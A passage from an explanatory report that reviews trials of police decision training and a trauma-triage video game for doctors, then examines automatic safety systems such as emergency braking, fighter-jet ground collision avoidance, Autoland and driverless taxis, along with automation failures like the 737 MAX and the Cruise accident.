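| Uses of non-lethal force, per 1,000 officers | 38.1 | 29.2 | 23% lower |
| Discretionary arrests, per 1,000 officers | 36.8 | 28.4 | 23% lower |
| Days off for injury, per officer | 1.18 | 0.61 | 49% lower |

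Discretionary arrests are for charges such as disorderly conduct or disobeying an officer, and the researchers thought officers often make them out of irritation. They account for about 2% of all arrests. Trained officers also arrested 11% fewer Black people, although the course contained very little about race. They made as many traffic stops and recovered as many guns as other officers, so they were not simply doing less police work.

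The size of the effect on force is very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of nearly half to no fall, and the result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (*p* = 0.051). The effect on discretionary arrests just met it (*p* = 0.048). The trial may have underestimated the training's effect, because trained and untrained officers worked side by side and the untrained officers may have picked up some of the new habits.

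The records cannot show whether officers became better at recognising danger or merely more reluctant to use force, because nobody knows how many of these encounters required force. Dangerously reluctant officers might be injured more often, but trained officers took fewer days off for injury. This is only indirect reassurance, because the days off include injuries from falls and car crashes. The researchers also had not planned to analyse days off when they registered the trial.

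#### Cost and fading

The course cost between $807 and $864 per officer. J-PAL's *A Cognitive Training to Improve Police Decision-Making* (2025), a briefing on the published trial, reports that fewer days off for injury saved $1,057 per officer in the first four months, which is more than the course cost.

That saving may not have lasted. In the working paper, trained officers took slightly fewer days off than the others in months 5 to 8 and more in months 9 to 12, but neither difference was statistically significant. If these estimates are right, the saving over the year shrinks to about $640, less than the cost of the training. However, this calculation leaves out the value of fewer arrests and less force, and the department would have had to pay for other training in those hours anyway.

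The effects on behaviour also weakened. In months 5 to 8, trained officers used force about as often as untrained officers but still made 26% fewer discretionary arrests. By months 9 to 12, the difference in arrests had disappeared. Over the whole year, trained officers used force 12% less often and made 18% fewer discretionary arrests. The estimates for each period are too imprecise to show when the benefit ended, but Dube and colleagues conclude that officers would need refresher training within the year.

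#### Why the trial could not measure lethal force

The trial provides almost no evidence outside the simulator about the decision to shoot, which has the shortest deadline and the gravest consequences. The 2,070 officers were involved in only 20 incidents of lethal force in the year after the training. If training prevented 23% of such incidents, there would be about 10 in the untrained group and 8 in the trained group, a difference that could easily arise by chance. For an 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size, researchers would need to follow about 27,000 officers in each group for a year, in total about five times the whole Chicago police force.

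### Why have other police courses had mixed results?

Most other courses with the same aim teach de-escalation, which means calming an encounter so that officers need less force or none. Officers learn to listen, keep their distance and stay behind cover. This training can improve their judgement, and the distance and cover also give them more time to decide, because a man with a knife is a less immediate threat from across a car park than from across a kitchen table.

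Until recently, nobody knew whether de-escalation training worked for police. Engel and Cherkauskas (2026), in *Reassessing Police De-Escalation Training*, note that a 2020 review found 64 evaluations of such training, mostly for nurses and psychiatric staff, and none for police. They identify eight reasonably rigorous studies of how training affects police behaviour in the field, several of them led by Engel. The table compares the Chicago results with those of two other trials in their review and a British trial.

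| Place | Training | Officers | Use of force | Injuries to the public | Injuries to officers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago | 16 hours | 2,070 | 23% lower | Unclear | 49% fewer days off |
| Indianapolis | 8 hours | 1,563 | 20% lower | 25% lower | No effect |
| Avon and Somerset, England | 2 days | 1,843 | 10.9% less likely in a given week | About a third less likely when officers used force | No change |
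| Virginia Beach | 11 hours | 294 | No effect | Not measured | Not measured |

The Indianapolis course, called ICAT, has also had good results in Louisville, Kentucky. CrimeSolutions' *Integrating Communications, Assessment, and Tactics (ICAT) De-Escalation Training*, an entry in a US Justice Department database, reports about 26% fewer injuries to citizens there.

The English course consists entirely of practice scenarios. King's College London's *Police use of force* (2024) describes one in which officers hear only that a neighbour has reported shouting, a loud bang and then silence. They may find a bickering couple who cooperate, or an aggressive man with a knife. Officers repeat each scenario several times at different levels of danger, so they cannot tell from the briefing which response they will need.

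The Virginia Beach trial also measured how officers behaved before any force became necessary. McLean, Bussey and colleagues (2026), in *Police de-escalation training and its effects on communication*, studied footage from officers' body cameras. Trained officers communicated better but did not use force less often. Nix, one of the researchers, suggests in *Does De-Escalation Training Actually Reduce Police Use of Force?* that this is because force is rare and also depends on the threat, the citizen's behaviour and the kind of call. But the trial was small. If its 294 officers used force as often as untrained officers in Chicago, they used it about 11 times a month in total, and a fall of a fifth would be hard to detect.

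In a trial in Tempe, Arizona, White, Orosco and Watts (2023) found that use of force declined after the training among both trained and untrained squads, probably because of the pandemic. Without an untrained group, the decline would have looked like an effect of the training. Trained officers did, however, make less use of some types of force that are likely to cause injury.

Training officers to treat people fairly and respectfully can also change their behaviour. In *Reforming the police through procedural justice training* (Weisburd, Telep and colleagues, 2022), a randomised trial in several cities, officers who received an intensive form of this training made fewer arrests in high-crime areas and were less disrespectful to people there.

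A good course can help officers only if someone teaches it. Engel and Cherkauskas describe a two-day de-escalation course that the US Justice Department commissioned. The first group of police trainers learned to teach it, but none of them delivered the full course in their own departments.

A police department can also raise the threshold for using force by changing its rules. According to Engel and Cherkauskas, research since the 1970s has linked stricter rules to fewer police shootings, without any decline in officers' safety. Most of this evidence is correlational, so other differences between departments may explain the link. But a written rule still applies after officers have forgotten what they learned on a course.

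These trials make it likely that training can reduce the use of force, but not that every course does. Situational Decision-making still needs a second trial. Results for America's *Situational Decision-Making (Sit-D)* notes that the evidence comes from a single study in one city, yet J-PAL reports that Ohio's police training commission has already approved the course for use statewide.

### Why do emergency doctors keep patients they should transfer?

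Emergency doctors more often make the opposite mistake of failing to act on a real danger. Guidelines in the United States recommend that hospitals without a major trauma centre send severely injured patients to one. Many of these patients never go, particularly older ones, whose injuries can look less serious than they are. The trauma surgeon Deepika Mohan explains in the University of Pittsburgh School of Medicine's *Video Game Improves Emergency Doctor Trauma Triage Decision Making* that an older person with four broken ribs is as likely to die as a young person shot in the liver.

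Doctors who rely on pattern recognition compare each patient with their idea of a severe injury. A gunshot wound fits that idea, but an elderly person's fall at home may not. Ordinary practice gives doctors few chances to correct this idea. In hospital records from Pennsylvania, Mohan and colleagues found that the typical emergency doctor saw 588 injured patients a year, of whom only 9 were severely injured, and transferred 2 of those 9.

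Mohan and her colleagues therefore designed *Night Shift*, an adventure game in which the player is a young emergency doctor. Other characters praise or criticise the player's decisions, and the story shows what happens to patients whom the player fails to transfer. Players must also solve puzzles in under 90 seconds with limited information. The designers hoped that memorable stories would change the patterns doctors look for, which lectures and written guidelines had not done.

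*An Educational Video Game in Trauma Triage at Nontrauma Centers* (Mohan, Fischhoff and colleagues, 2025) reports that, in laboratory trials published in 2017 and 2018, a video game improved doctors' adherence to trauma triage guidelines by 11% to 18% in simulated cases. These trials could not show whether doctors would treat real patients differently.

### What the game changed in practice

The larger trial, *Using Serious Games to Increase the Implementation of Trauma Triage Guidelines* (Mohan, Chang and Fischhoff, 2026), randomly assigned 400 emergency physicians to the game and 400 to their usual continuing education. The game group played for two hours at first and then for 20 minutes every quarter. Over the following year, the 800 physicians treated 41,073 injured patients aged 65 or over in their own hospitals, and the researchers used insurance claims to see which patients the physicians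 transferred. Only 1,738 of the patients, or 4.2%, had severe injuries.

| | Game | Usual education | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undertriage | 49% (402 of 819) | 57% (527 of 919) | 7 points lower (13 lower to 0.8 lower) |
| Overtriage | – | – | 3 points lower (6 lower to 1 higher) |
| Death or readmission within 30 days | – | – | 0.4 points lower (5 lower to 4 higher) |

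The fall in undertriage is good evidence that a game can change decisions about real patients. The fall amounts to about one more correct transfer a year for every seven physicians who played. But the physicians still failed to transfer about half of their severely injured older patients, whereas the American College of Surgeons recommends a regional undertriage rate below 5%.

The trial did not show that patients lived longer or avoided readmission, but it was too small to rule out a worthwhile benefit. The game led to the transfer of only 7 more patients in every 100. If each additional transfer lowered a patient's chance of death or readmission by 20 percentage points, the overall rate would fall by 1.4 points, which is well within the confidence interval.

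The benefit also faded between sessions. According to the University of Pittsburgh School of Medicine, doctors followed the guidelines best in the 30 days after playing, then became less likely to do so until they played again. Only 67% of the game group completed all four sessions, so the average for the year includes many doctors who had not played for some time. Mohan suggests that 90 seconds of play each week might work better than 20 minutes each quarter, but nobody has tested this yet.

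### Better recognition or greater willingness to transfer?

Near the start of the trial, the researchers gave the same 800 physicians simulated cases to test whether the game had improved their sensitivity, as intended, or had lowered their threshold for transferring patients. In these cases, physicians who had played the game failed to transfer 22% of the severely injured patients, while the other physicians failed to transfer 38%.

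The game made physicians better at recognising severe injuries, but mostly it made them more willing to transfer patients. Sensitivity rose from 0.87 to 1.00, and the threshold fell from 0.53 to 0.14. Relative to the natural variation between physicians, the change in threshold was about three times as large as the change in sensitivity (0.6 standard deviations, against 0.2).

Signal detection theory shows how much each change contributed. The threshold figures make sense if they measure the distance from the average impression of a patient with minor injuries, instead of from the midpoint used for *c*. The share of severely injured patients whom physicians miss is then

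Φ(threshold − sensitivity)

where Φ is the same normal-curve conversion as in the formula for choosing between gambles. For physicians who had not played, this is Φ(0.53 − 0.87), or 37%, close to the observed 38%. The share of patients with minor injuries whom they transfer is Φ(−threshold), or 30%. The same formulas show what would happen if only one of the two measures changed.

| | Severe injuries missed | Minor injuries transferred |
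|---|---|---|
| No game | 37% | 30% |
| Only sensitivity changes | 32% | 30% |
| Only the threshold changes | 23% | 44% |
| Both change | 19% | 44% |

The lower threshold accounts for most of the improvement and all of the increase in unnecessary transfers. This trade-off may still be worthwhile. The American College of Surgeons accepts overtriage of up to 50% if this keeps undertriage below 5%, because it considers missing a severe injury much worse than transferring a patient unnecessarily.

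#### Did unequal completion distort the comparison?

In the game group, 87% of physicians used the simulation, but only 58% of the comparison group did. This is probably because the game group received a tablet worth about $300, while the comparison group received a $100 gift card, and only if they finished. If the physicians who dropped out were unusually good or bad at triage, the comparison would be misleading.

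Dropout is unlikely to explain the whole difference in undertriage. If the missing physicians in the game group would have done as well as those who took part, the two groups would be equal only if the missing physicians in the comparison group had transferred every severely injured patient, since 58% of 38% is 22%. The researchers' own checks also left their conclusions unchanged. The small difference in sensitivity is less certain, because a modest difference in who dropped out could have produced it.

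#### Why did overtriage rise only in the simulation?

Both studies measured overtriage as the share of transferred patients who had only minor injuries. In the simulation, it was 39% among physicians who had played the game and 34% among the others. In real hospitals, the two groups did not differ significantly. Mohan takes this as some reassurance that the game improved diagnosis rather than just making doctors more willing to transfer patients.

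A rough calculation supports that view. The Pennsylvania doctors transferred about 2.6% of patients with minor injuries. If the doctors in the trial transferred the same share, and a lower threshold alone had raised their transfers of severely injured patients from 43% to 50%, overtriage would have risen by about 6 percentage points. The trial's confidence interval extends only to a rise of 1 point. This evidence is only suggestive, because the expected rise would be smaller if the trial's doctors usually transferred more patients with minor injuries.

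The simulation may also be a poor guide to doctors' thresholds for transferring patients. In what appears to be the same simulation, Mohan and colleagues compared decisions by 38 of the Pennsylvania doctors with their hospital records. Doctors who were more willing to transfer simulated patients were not noticeably more willing to transfer real ones. The researchers had made the simulation easier to use than real hospital procedures, and they suspect this affected the doctors' willingness to transfer. Sensitivity in the simulation correlated moderately with sensitivity in practice (0.46), but only among doctors who saw at least 10 severely injured patients a year.

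The improvement in recognition may therefore have carried over to real patients better than the willingness to transfer them did. Timing could also explain part of the difference. Physicians had up to three weeks to play the game and complete the simulation, whereas the hospital results cover a year in which the effect repeatedly faded.

### What do the two trials have in common?

Both trials trained people who were already experienced. The Chicago officers had served for at least two years. The physicians had practised for a median of 10 years, and 94% had completed the standard course on trauma care. A few hours of training still changed both groups' decisions, which suggests that ordinary experience had not taught them everything they could learn.

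In both programmes, people made decisions about realistic cases and then learned what they had overlooked. This may be why the programmes worked, but neither trial compared its programme with lectures on the same material. The designers of each programme also helped to test it. Random assignment and official records limit how much the designers' hopes could have influenced the results, but independent trials would be more convincing.

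The programmes changed behaviour in opposite directions because they addressed different mistakes. The usual mistake for police officers was a false alarm, using force on a harmless person, while for doctors it was a miss, keeping a severely injured patient at a small hospital. Neither "slow down" nor "act sooner" suits every profession, so an organisation has to find out which mistake its staff make too often before it chooses a training course.

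Neither trial measured response times on the job, and participants had minutes to make many of the decisions. Physicians spent an average of 2.7 minutes on each simulated case, enough time to order a scan or reconsider a first impression. Police officers often have several minutes between a radio call and their arrival, and the Chicago course taught them to use that time. In seven of its exercises, officers listened to a recorded call as if they were driving to the scene, and discussed what they might find and what they could do. An officer who has already considered that the man in the alley may be holding a phone has less to work out when the man raises his hand.

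## What happens when an automatic system acts without waiting for a person?

Even well-trained people need time to respond to danger, and a machine that acts by itself avoids most of that delay. On the road and in fighter jets, such machines have prevented crashes that warnings had failed to prevent. But when a machine acts wrongly, its speed leaves people little time to correct it.

### Automatic emergency braking

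Automatic emergency braking uses radar, cameras or both to measure the distance to the vehicle ahead and how fast the gap is closing. It then calculates the time to collision, which drivers judge poorly until the other vehicle is near. Most systems warn the driver first. If the driver does not respond and the time to collision falls below a set limit, the system applies the brakes.

Physics determines how long the system can wait. A car closing at speed *V* on a stationary vehicle can still stop if it starts braking when the time to collision is at least

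*V* / (2*a*)

where *a* is its deceleration under full braking. At 50 km/h (13.9 metres per second) and a deceleration of 8 metres per second every second, that is 0.9 seconds. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to respond to a warning would need it 2.4 seconds before the collision. Many situations that look dangerous at 2.4 seconds are harmless, because the driver is already about to brake or change lanes. At 0.9 seconds, few are. A system that brakes can therefore wait for stronger evidence than a system that only warns, and can raise fewer false alarms without missing more dangers.

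The newest injury figures come from PARTS's *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025). PARTS is a partnership in which carmakers and NHTSA share data for the non-profit MITRE Corporation to analyse. The study matched equipment records for 98 million vehicles from model years 2015 to 2023 with police reports of crashes in 16 US states. The table covers crashes in which the car ran into the vehicle in front.

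| | Reduction with automatic braking (95% confidence interval) | Crashes by cars with the system | Crashes by cars without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| All rear-end crashes | 49.1% (48.5% to 49.7%) | 115,223 | 467,498 |
| Moderate or worse injury | 55.3% (53.8% to 56.8%) | 8,375 | 37,663 |
| Serious or fatal injury | 41.8% (36.2% to 46.9%) | 1,064 | 4,680 |

The reductions cannot be calculated from crash counts alone, because the two groups of cars were driven different amounts. The researchers allowed for this by using control crashes, of a kind that automatic braking should not affect. If, for every 100 control crashes, cars without the system run into another vehicle 100 times and cars with it do so 51 times, the estimated reduction is 49%. The researchers also adjusted for differences such as the driver's age, the weather and the speed limit.

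The smaller reduction in serious and fatal crashes may be due to high speeds and impaired drivers. At 100 km/h, the car in the example would have to start braking 48 metres from the obstacle instead of 12, so its sensors would have to detect it from four times as far away.

Automatic braking for pedestrians, cyclists and other people outside vehicles has been much less effective, reducing crashes that injured them by 8.5% (confidence interval 3.6% to 13.2%). One likely reason is that a person can step into the road when the car is already too close to stop, whereas a vehicle ahead is usually in view for some time.

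Automatic braking systems are improving. PARTS's *A Study on Real-world Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2023 Advanced Driver Assistance* (2025) found that they prevented 46% of rear-end crashes in cars from model years 2015 to 2017 and 52% in those from 2021 to 2023. They also worked better in lighter vehicles, with about 4% fewer crashes for each 1,000-pound decrease in weight.

The data in these studies show whether a car left the factory with automatic braking, but not whether the driver had turned it off. New cars without the system have also become rare, which makes it hard to separate the effect of automatic braking from other advantages of a new car. The researchers subtracted an estimate of those advantages for models from 2020 onwards. According to NHTSA's *Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety*, the US transport department pays for the whole programme, but every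 decision needs the agreement of all participants, including the carmakers, so a carmaker could in principle block an embarrassing study. The partnership has published weak results for several other features, which is somewhat reassuring.

PARTS's latest study, *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2026), looked for conditions in which automatic braking may need improvement. Cars with the system made up an unusually large share of those in rear-end crashes when the driver was older, the road curved or the surface was wintry. The last two findings have plausible physical explanations, since on a bend a car's sensors may point away from the vehicle ahead, and on ice the car takes longer to stop. But the study did not measure effectiveness directly, so it can only suggest where to investigate.

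### How much does braking add to a warning?

The best evidence on the value of not waiting for the driver comes from PARTS's *Real-world Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2020 Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2022). It compared cars that only warned the driver, and cars that also braked automatically, with cars that did neither.

| | Warning only | Warning and braking |
|---|---|---|
| All rear-end crashes | 16% fewer | 49% fewer |
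| Rear-end crashes with any injury | 19% fewer | 53% fewer |

Of every 100 rear-end crashes that would happen without either feature, 84 still happen with warnings alone and 51 with warnings and automatic braking. Automatic braking therefore prevents about 39% of the crashes that warnings alone do not, and about 42% of those that cause an injury.

Faster reaction accounts for only part of this gain. Some drivers ignore a warning, brake too gently or switch the warning off, and the study could not distinguish these cases from slow responses. Carmakers also did not choose at random which cars would brake automatically, so the two kinds of car may have differed in other ways. Still, the difference is large and consistent with many drivers responding to warnings too late.

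Automatic action does not always help so much. PARTS found that lane-departure warnings had no significant effect on crashes in which a single car ran off the road. Cars that could also steer back into the lane had 5.3% fewer of these crashes. A small steering correction may not be enough if the driver is asleep or going much too fast for a bend.

### Pulling a fighter jet away from the ground

Fighter pilots sometimes fly a working aircraft into the ground. They may have fainted in a hard turn, lost their sense of which way is up, or concentrated too long on a target. *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024) reports that such crashes account for 75% of deaths among F-16 pilots. Most fighters used to rely on warnings to pull up, which a pilot who has fainted cannot respond to. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test* (Whitcomb, Processor and colleagues,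 2011) argued that any further large fall in accidents would require a system that also takes control.

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, does this without any additional sensors. It combines the aircraft's own measurements of its position and motion with a digital map of the terrain. Skoog (2009), in *Automatic Collision Avoidance Technology / Fighter Risk Reduction Project*, describes how it works:

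1. The computer scans the map ahead of the aircraft and keeps the highest point at each distance, which gives a simple profile of the ground.
2. It predicts the path the aircraft would follow in a recovery that began after a short delay. The aircraft would roll upright, pull up at 5 g (five times the force of gravity) and climb.
3. It compares this path with the profile, allowing for errors in both.
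4. If the path comes too close to the ground, the autopilot carries out the recovery and then returns control to the pilot.

The engineers measured safety margins by the available reaction time, which is how many seconds longer the recovery could have waited before it was too late. They used time because height alone is a poor measure of danger. An aircraft 300 metres up will reach the ground in 30 seconds if it is sinking at 10 metres per second, but in only 1.5 seconds if it is diving vertically at 200 metres per second. The first test runs left at least four seconds. The team then reduced the margin in steps to three, two and finally 1.5 seconds, stopping sooner if the crew was uncomfortable.

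The system acts late on purpose. Its designers' first priority was to do no harm, followed by not impeding the pilot and then preventing collisions. Pilots often fly close to the ground deliberately, so a system that stepped in early would keep interrupting ordinary missions. Waiting also lets the system treat the lack of a reaction as evidence of trouble, because a pilot who was conscious and knew where the aircraft was would already have reacted (Aviation Today, 2018).

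Skoog, who managed the project at NASA, recalls in Plane & Pilot's *Future Flight* that fighter pilots accepted this argument. They told him that if they had only a split second left, they had obviously misunderstood the situation and would rather be out of the loop. In most cases the system takes control for a second or less. The pilot need not act but can override the system, according to Defence Blog.

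The US Air Force began installing Auto GCAS on F-16s in September 2014. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that the system made its first save during a steep strafing attack, when it pulled the aircraft up a split second before impact. Thuloweit's *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor* describes another case, in which a trainee from an allied country had lost consciousness.

The Air Force Research Laboratory's (AFRL) *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* reports 11 aircraft and 12 pilots saved, while Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* reports 12 saves and 13 pilots. Both organisations helped to develop the system, and neither provides a comparison group or the number of hours flown. Counting a save also requires a judgement that the aircraft would otherwise have crashed, although this is easy to accept when an unconscious pilot is diving towards the ground. AFRL also says the system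 can prevent 98% of such crashes, but this is a claim about capability, not an observed fall in deaths.

An FAA-sponsored report by LeClair, Stone and Winiecki (2024), *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) Certification*, concludes that Auto GCAS significantly reduced ground crashes among military fighters, where systems that relied on the pilot had not reduced them enough. In light aircraft, such crashes remain common even with terrain warnings on board. The report draws on flight tests of an experimental version for light aircraft, which flew 53 times for a total of 61 hours with few unnecessary activations. These tests show that the idea is practical, but they involved far too little flying to show how many lives it would save.

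### Landing when the pilot cannot

Garmin's Autoland deals with a slower emergency, in which the pilot of a small aircraft can no longer fly. It selects a suitable airport, taking account of weather, terrain and fuel, then flies there, lands and stops the aircraft. According to The Air Current, a pilot or passenger can start it by pressing one button. It can also start automatically, for example after a prolonged emergency descent. Another Garmin feature begins that descent when the cabin pressure is abnormally low.

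Autoland can give a pilot much longer to respond than automatic braking gives a driver, because an aircraft on autopilot keeps flying when nobody is at the controls. Telling whether the pilot needs help is difficult, because the computer cannot directly observe that someone has fainted and has to infer it from what they do or fail to do.

Garmin Autoland was first used in a real emergency on 20 December 2025, when it landed a Beechcraft King Air B200 near Denver after the aircraft lost cabin pressure. AIN's *Garmin Autoland Logs First In-service Activation* (2025) reports that neither of the two pilots on board was incapacitated. Air traffic controllers could not have known this, because the aircraft had lost communication with them, as an FAA statement quoted in ABC News' *Small plane lands itself safely with Autoland system in 1st use* (2025) confirms. FLYING's *Garmin Autoland Passes First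 Real-World Test* reports that the pilots were confused at first, then chose to monitor the system rather than disengage it, because the flying conditions were complex.

Autoland was designed for incapacitated pilots, so in one sense this was a false alarm. It did no harm, because the pilots had a real emergency and needed to land anyway. They could also have taken back control at any time.

King Air Magazine reports that more than 1,700 aircraft now have Garmin's system. We can still learn almost nothing about its reliability from a single success, because even a system that fails 19 times out of 20 has a 5% chance of succeeding on its first attempt. Garmin's test landings are better evidence, but nobody can yet calculate a success rate in real emergencies.

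### Driverless taxis

A driverless taxi has no driver to wait for. Waymo's cars track other road users with cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Software predicts where those road users will go and continually updates the car's path and speed. Because it doesn't rely on a single trigger, as emergency braking does, the car can slow down long before a collision is imminent.

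Waymo says its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. The company compares their crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |

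Waymo's cars were in about 3 crashes with a serious injury or death, where human drivers would have been in about 58. Chance has some influence on an estimate based on so few crashes, but if the human figure is right, a rough calculation puts the true reduction in such crashes between about 85% and 99%.

The safety benefit depends strongly on the kind of crash. At intersections, Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes, compared with an expected 404 for human drivers. For rear-end crashes, the figures were 88 and 169. Waymo counts crashes regardless of who was at fault, and a car can do little to stop another driver from running into it.

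Waymo produced these figures about its own product, but there are several checks on them. US regulators require companies to report all driverless crashes with injuries or deployed airbags, scientific journals have published the methods, and anyone can download the data. The figures for human drivers come from police records for passenger vehicles on similar roads, excluding freeways, and are weighted towards the areas where Waymo drives most.

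Police never hear about many minor crashes, so Waymo assumes that 32% of injury crashes go unreported and raises the injury-crash rate for human drivers. Without this adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.6 per million miles and the reduction about 74% instead of 82%. Waymo does not adjust the rates for serious injuries or airbag deployments for underreporting.

The comparison is with people as they actually drive, including those who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. It therefore supports the claim that replacing ordinary drivers with Waymo's cars would reduce injuries on these streets, but it is weaker evidence that the cars are safer than an alert driver in a new car with automatic braking. The cities also had little snow, and the comparison could not adjust for the time of day, although crash rates are higher late at night.

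### How does automatic action cause harm?

An automatic system can reduce crashes on average and still fail in ways that a person would be unlikely to. It may act on false readings from a faulty sensor, apply a rule where it does not fit, respond to a danger that does not exist, or react to other machines faster than anyone can follow.

#### A faulty sensor: the Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing equipped the 737 MAX with software called MCAS that pushed the nose down if the aircraft seemed in danger of stalling. MCAS relied on a vane on the side of the fuselage that measured the angle at which the aircraft met the air. The aircraft had two of these vanes, but MCAS used only one at a time.

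On 29 October 2018 the sensor on a Lion Air flight read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS pushed the nose down, the captain raised it, and MCAS pushed it down again. This happened more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed into the sea, about 12 minutes after takeoff. On 10 March 2019 another false reading led to the crash of an Ethiopian Airlines flight six minutes after takeoff. The two accidents killed 346 people.

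The pilots had minutes to intervene. A day before the Lion Air accident, another crew had the same fault on the same aircraft, switched off the motor that moves the tail, and landed safely. But the pilots in the accident did not know that MCAS existed, and the false reading also set off several misleading warnings. The Ethiopian crew did switch off the motor, but by then the aircraft was flying too fast for them to turn the manual wheel. They appear from the flight data to have switched the motor back on, after which MCAS pushed the nose down again.

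Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and respond within four seconds. According to a 2020 report by the US House of Representatives' transport committee, one of Boeing's test pilots took more than 10 seconds to respond in a simulator and judged the result catastrophic.

The revised software compares the readings from both sensors and does nothing if they differ by 5.5 degrees or more. It acts only once each time the angle becomes too steep, and always weakly enough that pilots can overcome it by pulling on the control column.

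Requiring a second sensor to agree makes the software much less likely to act wrongly. Suppose each sensor gives a falsely high reading on one flight in 100,000, independently of the other. Software that relies on a single sensor will then act wrongly on one flight in 100,000, but software that needs both to agree will do so on only one in 10 billion. The two-sensor system will, however, be unavailable on about two flights in 100,000. That is acceptable for a system that pilots rarely need and that can crash the aircraft when it is wrong, but it would not be if a dangerous stall were as likely as a faulty sensor.

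#### An unforeseen situation: the Cruise accident

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise. The taxi braked hard but hit her and stopped. It then pulled over to the side of the road with her trapped underneath, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles per hour.

Pulling over is normally sensible after a minor collision, because a car stopped in a traffic lane is a hazard. The software had wrongly classified the accident as a side impact and did not detect that someone was under the car. In an engineering analysis that Cruise published in January 2024, the consultancy Exponent concluded that an alert human driver would have realised there had been an impact and would not have driven on without investigating.

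There was no such driver in the car. At the speeds Exponent reported, dragging someone 20 feet takes only about four seconds, so a remote employee could not realistically have understood the camera images and stopped the car in time to prevent this injury. The decision to move was not urgent, though, because the car was already stationary and waiting for a person to check would only have delayed clearing the lane.

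Cruise recalled all 950 of its cars and changed the software so that they would stay still after similar crashes. California had already suspended Cruise's permits, and General Motors stopped funding the driverless taxis in December 2024.

#### Braking for nothing

Automatic braking can also stop a car when there is nothing in front of it. In October 2021, Tesla sent an update to drivers testing its driver-assistance software. Some cars gave false collision warnings or braked unexpectedly because a communication fault between two computer chips made them misjudge the speed of other vehicles. Within hours, Tesla began disabling the affected features or restoring the previous software. It then corrected the fault and recalled 11,704 cars. Tesla said it knew of no crashes or injuries.

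A driver may be able to cancel false braking by pressing the accelerator, but only after it has begun. The driver needs about a second to react, and in one second a car braking at 5 m/s² slows by 18 km/h, which puts the driver behind in the most danger.

The danger from false braking depends on how long it lasts. Suppose two cars are travelling at 108 km/h and the second driver takes 1.5 seconds to react, then brakes as hard as the first car. If the false braking lasts one second, the gap between them shrinks by 7.5 metres. If the first car brakes to a standstill, the gap shrinks by 45 metres. A driver following one second behind has a gap of 30 metres, which is enough to avoid a collision in the first case but not in the second. Designers can therefore make false alarms much less harmful by having the system release the brakes as soon as the evidence of danger disappears.

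Regulators can test for false alarms directly. NHTSA's 2024 rule on automatic braking, for example, includes tests in which a car must not brake hard for a steel plate in the road or for parked cars on either side.

#### Fast systems that react to one another: the flash crash

On 6 May 2010, a widely traded contract on the future value of US shares lost more than 5% in four and a half minutes. In *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, the US securities and futures regulators (SEC and CFTC, 2010) traced the fall to an investment company's program for selling 75,000 of these contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or time.

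High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and quickly began selling them to one another. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. This raised trading volume without adding lasting buyers, and the selling program sold faster as volume rose. The programs, each following its own rule, together made the fall worse. US authorities later also blamed a trader in London who had placed large orders that he intended to cancel.

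No person could have worked out what was happening in those 14 seconds. An automatic safeguard at the Chicago exchange stopped trading in the contract for five seconds, which gave other buyers time to enter the market, and the price then began to recover. Some shares kept falling for a few more minutes, and a few traded for as little as one cent.

Regulators responded with more automatic pauses. Since 2013, US exchanges have blocked trades in a share at prices outside a band around its average price over the previous five minutes. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that share stops for at least five minutes. Regulators also tightened the market-wide limits, so that a 7% fall in the main share index stops all trading for 15 minutes. Such falls stopped trading four times in March 2020.

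An automatic trading halt gives people time to think, but it can also deprive them of information. On 24 August 2015, there were 1,278 such halts in 471 shares and funds. A fund's price depends on the shares it holds, so traders had trouble valuing funds when some of those shares had stopped trading. Whether it is safe to halt one market therefore depends on what is happening in the others.

### When is it safe to let a machine act?

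Automatic braking and Auto GCAS each have one narrow task, and both can measure danger as the seconds left before it is too late to act. Their sensors are usually accurate enough to do this, and when they are wrong, the result is usually a moment of unnecessary braking or an unwanted climb. The five-second pause in Chicago shared most of these qualities, although it dealt with prices instead of obstacles.

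MCAS also had a narrow task, but it relied on one sensor, and when it acted by mistake it pointed the aircraft at the ground. An action that is usually harmless can do terrible harm in a particular situation, as pulling over did in the case of the Cruise taxi. Designers therefore have to ask what the action would do if the system's assessment of the situation were wrong, and whether the system could safely stop and wait instead.

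Driverless taxis are the main exception, because city driving is a broad task. The case for them rests on hundreds of millions of miles of driving in a limited number of places, and is weaker for roads and weather that those miles didn't cover. Few other systems can build up so much experience before people have to decide whether to trust them.

Some automatic systems lack a good measurement of the hazard. Auto GCAS can find the ground on a stored map because the ground does not move, but another fighter can turn at any moment. AFRL developed a system to prevent collisions with both the ground and other aircraft, and tested it successfully in flight in 2017. The Air Force could not put it into service because the aircraft lacked a suitable data link for exchanging their positions, speeds and altitudes. The US defence department projected that the system would save 18 aircraft and eight pilots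 by 2040.

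## Can a person supervise an automatic system and step in in time?

People can supervise an automatic system if they have time to examine what it does and still know how to do the job themselves. They are bad at catching a rare failure within seconds, and they get worse at it after the system has worked well for a long time. When the system is better at the task than they are, their corrections can do more harm than good.

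### The ironies of automation

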